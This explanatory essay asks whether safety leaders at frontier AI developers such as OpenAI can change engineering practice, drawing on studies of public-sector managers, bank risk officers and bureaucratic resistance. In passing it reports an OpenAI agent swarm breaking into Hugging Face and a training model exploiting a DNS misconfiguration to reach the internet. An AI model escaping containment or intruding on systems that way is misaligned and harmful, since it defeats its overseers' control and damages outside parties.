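# Whether appointed safety leaders can change engineering practice at frontier AI developers

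## Who the appointed safety leaders are and what they would have to change

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies, and the governments that deal with them, have created posts to make that work safer. The posts include head of safety, head of preparedness, responsible scaling officer (Anthropic's term), member of a board safety committee, and director of a government testing body. People who know the companies well disagree about whether anyone in such a post can change what researchers and engineers do.

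A developer can easily create a post for a safety leader. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who readies the company for severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). That salary is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But creating the post does not itself change the habits, tools or deadlines of the engineers who already work there.

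David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in the autumn of 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed its problems on its culture and its rush from one launch to the next, and argued that more rules would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since made a similar claim in a lawsuit, so far unproven, that OpenAI put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

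In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems to cut models in training off from the internet, and later held back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Practice at a frontier developer can therefore change quickly, but it is much less clear that an appointed leader caused these changes. OpenAI dates the rebuilding from the incident, and its head of safety systems was leaving that same month.

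### Three kinds of appointee

The company safety leader is an employee, usually a senior one. OpenAI has several. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the preparedness post early in 2026, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would work with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Johannes Heidecke ran safety systems until July 2026. Saachi Jain then became interim head, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose title was expanded to vice president of research and safety, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

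An appointed safety leader manages a team, such as the one that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The engineers who build training tasks or work towards a release date normally report to someone else, so the safety leader has to persuade them or rely on the authority of a manager who oversees both groups. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject them.

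The July reorganisation was partly an attempt by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, to give safety work an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In his memo to staff, he cited faster training, shorter release cycles and harder safety coordination, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A manager who runs both research and safety can give researchers instructions, where a separate head of safety might only be able to ask, but that manager also has research results to deliver.

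A board member is further from the engineering work. Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend), has joined the boards of the company and of its nonprofit. He also sits on the nonprofit board's safety and security committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. The nonprofit board governs safety practices at the for-profit company. Directors can demand documents and question or, as a last resort, replace a chief executive. They do not assign engineers' daily work, and most of what they know comes from management.

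Government appointees have no authority over engineers at private developers. Some are political appointees, who are chosen by an elected leader and normally leave with that leader. They depend on career staff, the permanent employees who serve under successive appointees. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In November a Justice Department statement called him the force's chair, as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Clayton can direct intelligence officials, but he cannot give orders to engineers at OpenAI, and the safety pact that the White House agreed with the companies is voluntary.

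The American testing body is in an even weaker position. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director served for only days in April 2026, and the next served for a few months, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The venture capitalist David Sacks, the White House's first AI czar of the present term, also stepped down during the year.

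The table lists the main posts at OpenAI and in the US government, with the latest report of who holds each one, up to December 2026. Several names come from July reports and may be out of date.

| Post | Holder | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president of research and safety, OpenAI | Mia Glaese | Stan, July 2026 |
| Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Saachi Jain (interim) | Stan, July 2026 |
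| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Dylan Scandinaro | The Decoder, on his hiring; Engadget, July 2026, on the post |
| Chair, safety and security committee, OpenAI Foundation board | Zico Kolter | Axios, on Christiano's appointment |
| Member of the same committee | Paul Christiano | Axios, on his appointment |
| Chair, Super Intelligence Force, US government | Jay Clayton | Engadget, November 2026 |
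| Director, CAISSI, US Commerce Department | No permanent director; the head of its parent institute is acting | Associated Press, November 2026 |

### What they would have to change

Engineering practice means what technical staff do when they train, test, connect and release models, which a policy document may or may not describe accurately. The easiest way to see where a safety leader could intervene is to follow a model from its first training run to its public release.

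Work begins with pretraining, in which software feeds the model an enormous collection of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next piece of data well. The run can last for months, and engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. A safety leader might want staff to test checkpoints for dangerous capabilities at intervals set before the run starts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, already includes evaluation schedules that cover the training period. The change would require a different schedule and budget, because the testers would need computing time that the main run also needs.

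The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL) training, in which the model tries tasks and software adjusts it towards the behaviour that scores well. Each task needs an environment, an artificial workplace with tools and a scorer that marks the result. The person who builds an environment often knows best whether the model could fool the scorer or use a tool to reach outside the environment, but that person also wants it in use soon. A safety leader would have to change who approves RL environments, and might insist that a second engineer approve each one before training begins.

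Small technical choices matter a lot at this stage. On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to get limited internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal would be a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a particular system or run is safe enough in its setting, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration.

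Employees usually start working with a model before the public does. Many now use it as an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks using software tools with little supervision. According to ITHome, OpenAI staff can give a model in internal use access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. An engineer rushing to repair a fault may grant broad access and sort out the permissions later. A safety leader might want to limit who may connect a model to the internet or to a live system, and to make each permission expire. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which helps catch unsafe connections but doesn't restrict who can make them.

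Alongside all this, testers try to find out what the model can do and how it behaves under pressure. METR lists an intention to test hard enough not to underestimate a model among the common elements. Testers can try far less in two days than in two weeks, so a leader might want the evaluators, not the product team, to decide when testing is finished. Tests also need their own containment. In August 2026 OpenAI still had a significant number of training and evaluation workloads on hold because staff had not yet moved them to systems that met its new security requirements.

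Release is the last stage, and the one with a set date. If the safety work is unfinished when that date arrives, someone either postpones the launch or shortens the work. A leader who could make postponement the normal outcome would change a good deal, including how hard people working on earlier stages push to finish on time.

### Why an instruction may not reach the work

Suppose a safety leader forbids training environments from having any route to the internet. An engineer builds one that downloads software packages from an internal server, which fetches them from the internet. The engineer sincerely answers no to the approval form's question about internet access, because the environment connects only to a company machine. The leader has forty forms to read that day and cannot tell this answer from a correct one.

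Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal is the person who wants something done, and the agent (not an AI agent here) is the person who does it. The agent knows more about the work, the principal cannot watch all of it, and the two may want different things. In the example, the leader did not get what the order required, even though nobody lied.

The standard remedies are closer supervision, payment for results, and hiring people who already share the principal's aims. Payment for results works badly for safety because serious accidents are rare, so a careful team and a lucky one can finish the year with the same record. Supervision takes time from people who understand the work, and they are also in demand on every other project.

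The safety leader is also someone's agent. A board relies on the chief executive, who relies on the safety leader, who relies on the engineers, and each of them passes on only part of what they know. A government appointee is outside this chain and depends on what the company chooses or has to disclose. Leaders may not always want more caution than their staff. Robinson, an employee, wanted more caution than he found at his company.

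An organisation can also go for years with a gap between what it orders and what its staff do. In the classic explanation, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, the organisation keeps it for outsiders to see but lets staff carry on much as before, and managers avoid looking too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. In AI safety, it means that a developer adopts a formal policy or post while the daily work goes on unchanged.

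Frontier developers have reasons to appoint a safety leader without changing engineering practice. Regulators, customers and worried employees like to see someone in the role, but delaying a launch lets rivals get ahead. A chief executive can appoint a head of safety in good faith and still never get round to changing anyone's deadlines.

Robinson's criticism does not by itself prove decoupling at OpenAI. He objected to a reactive approach, in which the company repairs problems after they appear, and a company can follow all its written rules and still be reactive. Proving decoupling would require a written rule and logs of engineers bypassing it.

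### Four degrees of change

Decoupling makes "did the leader change anything?" too coarse a question. The rule about internet access in training can illustrate how far a change might get.

1. The policy is written. Management has adopted a text that forbids live internet access during training. Halting conditions, evaluation schedules and accountability arrangements in METR's comparison all reach at least this far, and the comparison alone cannot establish that they reach further.
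2. A gate exists. A gate is a point that work cannot pass until staff have met a stated condition and recorded it. The training system might refuse to start a run without a completed network check. The workloads that OpenAI kept on hold in August 2026 faced a gate of this sort.
3. Staff follow it when unobserved. Engineers make the check properly late on a Friday, with a launch coming and no reviewer about, and they don't label a frontier run as a small experiment to avoid it.
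4. It survives the leader's departure. The check is still there, and people still take it seriously, after the person who introduced it has gone and a successor has other priorities.

The steps can come in a different order. A careful team may have had a good habit for years before anyone wrote it down, and engineers may keep using a gate they find useful after the policy behind it is gone. Compliance also doesn't guarantee safety, since a model might find a hole in a network that every engineer had checked as the rule required.

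The degrees also differ in how much an outsider can learn about them. Anyone can read a published policy, and a company can demonstrate a gate to a visitor, but it is harder to find out what staff do unobserved. ITPro reported in November 2026 that OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who may see source code and monitoring systems and talk to the engineers responsible. That is enough access to notice people bypassing a gate. But staff who know an assessor is present are being observed, so logs from before the visit may be better evidence than anything the assessor watches.

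When a written safety policy outlasts the leader responsible for it, it is easy to assume that changes in engineering practice have lasted too. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of the head of preparedness post in 2024, as Rogelberg noted. The company issued a new version of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and advertised the job at the end of that year. The written policy therefore outlived Madry's time in the post, but we can't tell from these dates whether any engineer's routine did.

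## Judging the prospects: how much difference one leader has made

No study seems to have measured how a safety leader affects engineering practice at a frontier developer. The nearest evidence comes from studies of benefit offices, hospitals, government programmes, banks and universities. Some of these studies follow managers who run a whole workplace, which few safety leaders do. Others examine posts created to look after one risk or goal. Those posts are more like a safety leader's, but their effects are harder to measure.

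### Separating the leader from the workplace

Suppose one benefit office handles 100 claims per worker each month and another handles 80. The first office may have a better manager, or it may have better staff. If the two managers swap and both offices end up at 90, then the manager who started in the first office gets ten more claims per worker than the other manager in either office. So the managers account for ten claims of the original 20-claim gap, and the offices account for the rest.

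Economists call this a mover design, because it depends on people who move. If a manager never leaves an office that never has another manager, nobody can tell the two apart. Real moves are rarely neat swaps, so researchers combine many of them in a regression. In Italy, Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, split each office's productivity up like this:

log productivity = office effect + quarter effect + manager effect + everything else

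The office effect covers an office's fixed characteristics, such as its region. The quarter effect covers events that affect every office at once, such as a recession. Because productivity is in logarithms, the model treats a good manager as raising it by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of claims.

The design fails if managers move for reasons related to how an office is already changing. If headquarters always sent its best managers to offices that were starting to recover, those managers would get credit for the recovery. Sending the best managers to the worst offices does not bias the results, as long as those offices would otherwise have stayed about as bad.

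### Italian benefit offices and English hospitals

INPS, the Italian social security agency, employs about 30,000 people, who process claims for pensions, unemployment insurance and other benefits. Fenizia followed 494 of its offices and 851 managers from 2011 to 2017. About a quarter of the managers worked in more than one office, partly because an anti-corruption law makes the managers of main offices move every five years. She counted claims processed per worker, weighting each type by the time it should take.

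A manager one standard deviation better than average, or better than roughly five in six colleagues, raised an office's productivity by 10%. Differences between managers explained about 9% of the variation in productivity, a third as much as lasting differences between offices did.

The managers got this result without much formal power, since they could hardly ever fire anyone and a hiring freeze was in force. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring soon after a better manager arrived. INPS staff told Fenizia that good managers gave prestigious, better-paid tasks to more productive juniors, and she thinks some senior people left because of this. When an office got a manager who was 10% better, it had 4.9% fewer staff six quarters later. Its output rose by 1.7%, which could be chance. Offices with better managers were mostly doing the same work with fewer people, and the agency's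 index of speed and accuracy did not fall.

Fenizia's checks make it unlikely that headquarters was sending good managers to offices that were already improving. Productivity was flat in the year before a change of manager and then jumped, and offices that got a worse manager lost about as much as the others gained. She had to infer retirements from voluntary departures by people over 60, and managers of the smaller branches had some choice of posting. But the main weakness for applying the result elsewhere is how routine the work was. Every office used the same software and rules, and the agency had already decided what counted as good performance and paid managers a bonus for it.

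*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) applied a similar design to English NHS hospitals, which are much larger organisations. They have 4,500 employees on average, and their chief executives run them day to day. The data covered 469 chief executives between 2000 and 2013, of whom 95 had run two hospitals for at least two years each. The outcomes included staffing, waiting times, deaths after heart attacks and strokes, staff satisfaction and the hospital's surplus.

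For every group of outcomes, a standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the chief executives made no difference, but the test was probably picking up good and bad spells at particular hospitals, whoever was in charge. When the researchers randomly assigned the chief executives to hospitals they had not run and repeated the test 100 times, it was positive every time.

They also checked whether chief executives whose first hospital did better than expected had similar success at their second. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the whole difference carried over, and 0 that none of it did. For clinical results such as deaths and infections, the coefficient was −0.04. For measures such as waiting times and length of stay it was 0.20, but this was only weakly distinguishable from zero, and hospitals may have been choosing people who suited the direction they were already going in.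 Pay carried over more, with a coefficient of 0.28. Hospital boards kept paying some chief executives more than others, though the results did not follow them from job to job. The salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness may therefore reflect what the company hopes for more than what the person can do.

Hospital chief executives may still matter. A typical one stayed in a job for three years, and Janke and colleagues found some evidence that longer tenure and a better fit with the hospital made a difference. The mover design also misses a leader who cuts waiting times at one hospital and infections at the next, because it tests for the same improvement at both. So Janke and colleagues compared hospitals that had changed chief executive with similar hospitals that had not, and again found little effect. They found little sign, too, that the best chief executives went to the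 most troubled hospitals, which could have hidden their talent.

Both studies measure differences among people who got the job. If all NHS chief executives were about equally good, swapping one for another would change very little, even if a hospital could not function without one. A reform in Chile changed who got the job by changing how public hospitals selected their chief executives. Otero and Muñoz (2022), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, found that it cut hospital deaths by about 8%. Younger people who had studied management replaced older doctors with no management training, and the fall in deaths came from hospitals where the new chief executive had a management qualification. Higher pay did not explain the fall. So leaders can affect a large, complicated organisation, at least when the people available for the job differ enough.

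### Appointees and the officials under them

Another comparison is between government managers appointed by a president and those who rose through the civil service. The George W. Bush administration scored federal programmes with its Program Assessment Rating Tool, and *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) used the scores to compare programmes under the two kinds of manager. The sample covered more than 600 programmes and 242 managers, according to a Washington Post article quoted in ThinkProgress' *In Praise of Bureacrats*. Programmes under career managers got higher ratings, according to a summary by Good Authority, a political science site.

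An earlier version of the study suggested that career managers were rated higher because they had more experience in the agency and longer tenure, both of which were associated with better ratings. The appointees had more education and more varied careers, but these did not make them better managers, according to Nextgov's *Princeton study says federal careerists make better managers* (2005).

Nobody assigned managers to programmes at random, though, and some appointees may not have wanted their programmes to do well. Lewis (2011) discussed both problems, along with missing data, in *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"*. A president who dislikes a programme can choose someone to weaken it, and a poor rating then means the appointee has succeeded. A developer could likewise choose a safety leader because it expects that person not to delay launches. If launches then go ahead on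 time, we learn little about what a more determined leader could have done.

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu compared the same people over time. They matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, and followed procurement officers, who manage the government's purchases, as the presidency changed hands. The same officer shared the president's party in some years and not in others, so differences in skill between officers could not explain the result.

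Spenkuch and colleagues reported in the working paper that cost overruns were on average 8% higher than the mean overrun when the officer and president differed in party. The 8% applies to the overrun rather than the whole contract, so a mean overrun of $100,000 would rise to about $108,000. The researchers thought that misaligned officers were probably less motivated. Party registration is only a rough measure of disagreement, and a change of president brings many other changes. Still, few of these officers would have met the president, so a leader's arrival can apparently affect the work of people many levels below. An engineer who thinks a new safety leader's aims are mistaken might also do the required work less carefully, without openly resisting it.

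### Posts created to look after a risk or a goal

The closest counterpart to a safety leader is probably a bank's chief risk officer. Both are supposed to prevent rare, expensive disasters in an organisation that makes money by taking risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They collected details by hand on how the 74 largest listed companies organised their risk function.

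Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less tail risk (the danger of unusually large losses) during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk later. The working paper adjusted for lasting differences between banks, so the result does not merely reflect some banks always having been more careful. It also tried to account for the effect of a bank's risk on its controls. But the researchers could not randomly assign banks to strengthen their risk functions, and a bank that had become more cautious might have strengthened its risk function while cutting its risks for other reasons.

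The score measured strength and independence, and a bank does not gain either just by appointing a risk officer. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) noticed that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century and then bought far more of the new, complex derivatives. They argued that the officers encouraged this because the officers had come to see their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk. Pernell also thought that other managers became less careful once someone senior was in charge of risk, according to the University of Toronto. An engineer at a frontier developer could easily make a similar mistake and assume that a dangerous tool is safe because the safety team has not objected.

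These two results are compatible. A bank with a powerful, independent risk function may be safer, and a bank that appoints a chief risk officer but changes nothing else may become less careful. Neither study could rule out other causes, and holdings of derivatives are not the same as losses in a crisis.

Research on workplace diversity is further from AI safety than the bank research, but unlike the bank research, it directly compares giving someone responsibility with other ways of pursuing the same goal. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used federal workforce data from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. It found that making particular people or groups responsible for progress worked better than training meant to reduce managers' biases, or mentoring and networks for women and minority workers. A 2007 article in Stanford Social Innovation Review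 drew the lesson that organisations should hold themselves responsible for setting goals and meeting them.

However, a company that makes someone responsible for diversity may care more about it than its competitors do, and may have been changing its hiring anyway. *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring* (Bradley, Garven and colleagues, 2022) used hiring data from 2001 to 2016 for American universities with at least 4,000 students. It tested whether diversity grew faster after a university's first chief diversity officer arrived than it had been growing already, and found no significant effect on the hiring of academics or administrators.

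The published study extended the data to 2019. A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect. HR Dive, a trade publication, pointed out that chief diversity officers' duties can also include persuading people to stay and improving the general atmosphere. University departments usually choose their own academic staff, so a chief diversity officer may be asking for a change that other people control.

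### Why the results differ

Three differences could explain much of the disagreement: some work is easier to measure, some leaders control more of the work, and some organisations were changing before they appointed a safety leader. The table covers the first two.

| Study | How easy the result was to measure | What the leader controlled | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenizia | Easy: claims per worker | Who did which task, but little hiring or firing | 10% for a manager one standard deviation better |
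| Janke and colleagues | Mixed: many clinical and financial measures | Day-to-day running, under government targets | Little that carried over between hospitals |
| Lewis | Mixed: official ratings | A federal programme | Better ratings under career managers |
| Spenkuch and colleagues | Easy: cost overruns | The president did not manage the contracts | Overruns 8% above the mean overrun |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Fairly easy, but large losses were rare | More where the risk function was strong and independent | Lower tail risk |
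| Kalev and colleagues | Easy: who held which jobs | Varied, with explicit responsibility for progress | More progress than from training or mentoring |
| Bradley and colleagues | Easy: who was hired | Probably little of the hiring itself | No significant effect |

The simplicity of the work doesn't seem to fully explain when leaders matter. Janke, Propper and Sadun wrote in VoxEU that earlier research had found effects in small organisations and ones with simple tasks. Fenizia's offices and their own hospitals fit that pattern, but the Chilean hospitals don't. Nor do the chief diversity officers, who made no detectable difference to the number of new hires, even though hires are easy to count. A clear measure helps researchers see an effect and helps a manager know what to improve, but it doesn't give anyone the power to improve it.

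Control over the work, as distinct from formal authority, explains more of the pattern. An Italian manager could not fire a slow worker but could take away that worker's best assignments. An NHS chief executive had a more senior job, but a national body set the pay of doctors and nurses, and central government set the targets. This explanation is partly guesswork, because none of the seven studies was an experiment that varied how much control leaders had.

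The remaining explanation is that the appointment and the change share a cause. Suppose a bank's directors become alarmed, and in the same week they appoint a risk officer and tell the traders to cut their positions. Risk falls after the appointment, but it would have fallen even if the officer had done nothing. A shared cause can also hide an officer's effect. If a company appoints someone because conditions are getting worse, and conditions keep getting worse for a while, a useful officer will look ineffective.

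Comparing an organisation with itself over time rules out its permanent habits as an explanation, but not a change of mind among its directors. Checking the trend before the appointment, as Bradley and colleagues did, helps but misses a change that begins at the same time as the appointment. A better test would come from a law that required companies above a certain size to create the post and exempted those just below it. The larger companies would then get an officer whether or not their directors had become more worried.

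At OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in and the move of the safety teams under Mia Glaese both happened in July 2026, which makes their effects hard to separate. If engineers there are more careful a year later, the new reporting line may be part of the reason, but so may the shock of the break-in.

### What carries over to AI development

The most useful comparison for a safety leader depends on the job. Glaese manages researchers as well as safety staff, so she is somewhat like an Italian office manager, who could change what people worked on. A head of preparedness who tests models and writes recommendations is more like a chief diversity officer, and we should expect less from that role unless someone else enforces the recommendations. The bank research gives some reason to think that a strong, independent team can reduce rare disasters, but much less reason to think that a title alone can.

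In Italy, older civil servants who disliked a new manager retired. Similar departures could backfire at a frontier developer, because an engineer who dislikes a new safety leader can take their skills to a rival with fewer rules.

Serious accidents are also too rare to show whether a leader has succeeded. Suppose that each of five developers has a 10% chance of a serious accident in any year, and that better safety leaders cut this to 5%. If the accidents are independent, the chance that all five companies go three years without one rises from about 21% to 46%. Three years without an accident would be slightly encouraging, but this would also happen quite often if the leaders had achieved nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare dozens of banks because a crisis tested them all at once, but a similar crisis in AI would be too harmful to want for the sake of evidence.

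A developer can count something more frequent, such as training runs that started without a network check. It then needs to make sure that the checks are done properly. INPS audits 5% of each office's work twice a year, which makes it harder for a manager to look productive by letting standards slip. A safety leader who reports only the number of completed checks has no such safeguard against careless ones.

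The pace of the work also makes a leader's effect harder to measure. Fenizia could assume that an office stayed much the same from year to year, apart from its manager. At OpenAI, security requirements and release cycles have been changing, so a comparison of engineering practice before and after an appointment would mix these changes with the leader's effect. However, the fast pace may help the leader. Three years may not be long enough to turn round a hospital, but engineers need only days to add a check to the software that launches training runs, so a short tenure might matter less for changes of that kind.

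Finally, there are very few frontier developers to compare. Fenizia could compare managers only where a chain of moves connected their offices, so even her 494 offices split into 276 separate groups. Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI is a single link between two companies, which is far too little to estimate his effect. A developer could learn more by comparing its own teams. It could introduce a new approval rule for training environments to a random half of them, and to the rest three months later. Comparing the two halves during those months would help separate the rule's effect on what engineers did from the effects of other changes at the company. This would measure the effect of the rule but not of the leader, whose contribution might have been getting the company to adopt it.

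## Finding out who resists and why

A leader who has some control over the work still needs other people to do it. Some engineers who skip a safety check are resisting it because they think it is pointless, but others may have run out of time or have no tool that does it properly. The log entry is blank in every case, so the leader can't tell from it which reason applies. Political scientists have studied this problem in government agencies, where political appointees have to direct career staff.

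### What research on government staff predicts

Suppose a new safety leader requires a second engineer to approve every environment used in RL training. How engineers respond depends on why people in organisations follow orders, and the main studies of government staff reach different conclusions about that.

In *A Government of Strangers* (1977), Hugh Heclo emphasised how much Washington appointees depend on the permanent staff. The appointees he described barely knew their staff or one another, and about half could expect to leave within two years. The career staff knew how the agency worked and what had failed before. Heclo thought their failure to volunteer help was a bigger problem than open sabotage. An official who doubts a new policy can answer every question truthfully and still not mention the regulation that will block it. He advised appointees to offer cooperation and see who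 returned it, rather than trust everyone or treat the staff as enemies. On his account, the order about RL environments will probably miss some odd cases, because the engineers who know about them have no particular reason to mention them.

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson argued that what front-line staff do depends heavily on the situations they face each day and on what their profession has taught them to value. American workplace inspectors concentrated more on safety hazards, such as a missing guard rail, than on health hazards, such as a chemical that causes disease years later, partly because safety hazards are much easier to see. At the Federal Trade Commission, lawyers and economists developed different preferences without having to be ordered to. The lawyers liked cases they could take to trial quickly, since these gave them courtroom experience, while the economists preferred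 larger cases that might do more for consumers.

Wilson also sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what staff do and the results of that work. A safety leader can see that a second engineer approved an environment, but not whether the approval prevented an accident. Wilson called such organisations procedural and expected their managers to concentrate on whether staff follow the procedure. The engineer's other work is much easier to judge, because a training run produces scores within days or even hours. Wilson's account therefore predicts that engineers will give plenty of approvals, but quickly, and then return to the work whose results they can see.

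*Working, Shirking and Sabotage* (Brehm and Gates, 1997) looks more directly at how much difference a boss makes. It defines working as putting effort into a policy and sabotage as putting effort into undermining it. Shirking can come from laziness or dissent, and someone who neglects one policy out of dissent may work hard at everything else. Brehm and Gates combined mathematical models and computer simulations with surveys, observational studies and administrative records. Their cases included federal employees, social workers and police officers.

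Brehm and Gates found that employees acted mainly on their own preferences and those of their colleagues, while supervision explained little. They called one chapter "Why supervision fails to induce compliance". Supervisors have limited time, and employees who are unsure how seriously to take a rule can look at what the people around them do. If frontier developers work the same way, the approval rule will succeed on teams whose senior engineers believe in it and fail on teams whose senior engineers don't, even if the leader inspects both equally often.

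This finding is limited because much of the evidence on effort was self-reported by employees, and most of them also seem to have been committed to their jobs, which left supervisors little shirking to correct. Supervision might matter more where staff disagree more strongly with the policy. Still, the differences between individuals are useful to a safety leader. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, argued for studying individuals because treating an agency as a single unit hides its internal conflicts. A leader who asks whether "the engineers" resist can get an answer that averages together a team that does and a team that doesn't.

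If preferences matter so much, a leader could try to shape them. The US Forest Service did this, according to Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960), a study of five of its districts. Rangers worked far from headquarters and dealt every day with local people who wanted things from the forest, but they made much the same decisions as one another. The Service hired mostly trained foresters, taught them its methods and moved them often, so they became more attached to the Service than to any one place. It also had a detailed manual, inspections and daily work diaries, which made it hard for rangers to hide departures from policy. But by the time rangers ran a district, they generally wanted to do what headquarters would have told them to do.

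The Forest Service both shaped its rangers' preferences and checked their work, so we can't tell from Kaufman's study how much each contributed. Kaufman also worried that people who thought so much alike would be slow to take up new ideas. This would be a serious drawback in AI development, where an adequate check may be useless six months later. A safety leader who expects to stay two years may also not have time to build a profession. But a fast-growing developer has many new engineers to train, and they have not yet learned to treat a check as optional.

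These accounts might lead an appointee with unpopular aims to expect a fight. Marissa Martino Golden looked at whether such fights happen in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000). She interviewed career staff from four agencies whose work the Reagan administration wanted to cut back or redirect: the highway safety agency, the Food and Nutrition Service, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Environmental Protection Agency, including its time under Anne Gorsuch. Golden sorted the staff's responses into four categories, three of which came from the economist Albert Hirschman:

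- Exit means leaving the job.
- Voice means objecting, whether in a meeting, in a memo or by going to the press.
- Loyalty means carrying out the policy, even while disagreeing with it.
- Neglect means staying but putting in less effort or care.

Open resistance was less common than the stereotype of a stubborn bureaucracy suggests. Many career staff believed that an elected president had the right to set policy, even policy they disliked, and they had careers to protect. The civil rights lawyers argued with their appointees the most. That fits Wilson's point about professions, since lawyers are trained to argue and many of these had joined the division because they believed in its work. But Golden relied on interviews, and people probably recall arguments they had more readily than tasks they neglected.

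Few engineers are therefore likely to refuse the approval rule openly. More are likely to neglect it, for example by approving an environment in 30 seconds when it takes an hour to read. But engineers may be less loyal than Golden's officials, because nobody elected the safety leader and a good engineer can find another job more easily than a civil rights lawyer who wants to enforce federal law.

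### Whether "entrenched resistance" describes frontier developers

There is good evidence that many staff want more caution, at least in general, although the phrase suggests long-serving staff who oppose it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow development deliberately.

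The signatories included safety researchers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mark Chen, who reorganised OpenAI's safety teams that same month, also signed. So some of the people who set the pace of research signed the same statement as people who have to keep up with it. In a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development.

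But signing the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supported it but pointed out that the request was to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace now. People could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. OpenAI responded publicly that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. According to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, and Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

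The signatories also volunteered, so we can't infer from their number what share of engineers want more caution. We can't infer how they behave at work either, because an engineer could sincerely support an international agreement and still skip a network check.

Resignations are stronger evidence of how much some people care, because people give up more by leaving than by signing. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not give a specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's Zoë Hitzig left the same week over the company's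 advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Of the three, only Leike's complaint was plainly about how much weight the company gave to safety. Some people who have stayed also have doubts. An Anthropic researcher told The New Yorker that he often wondered whether they should just stop, according to Tech Brew (2026).

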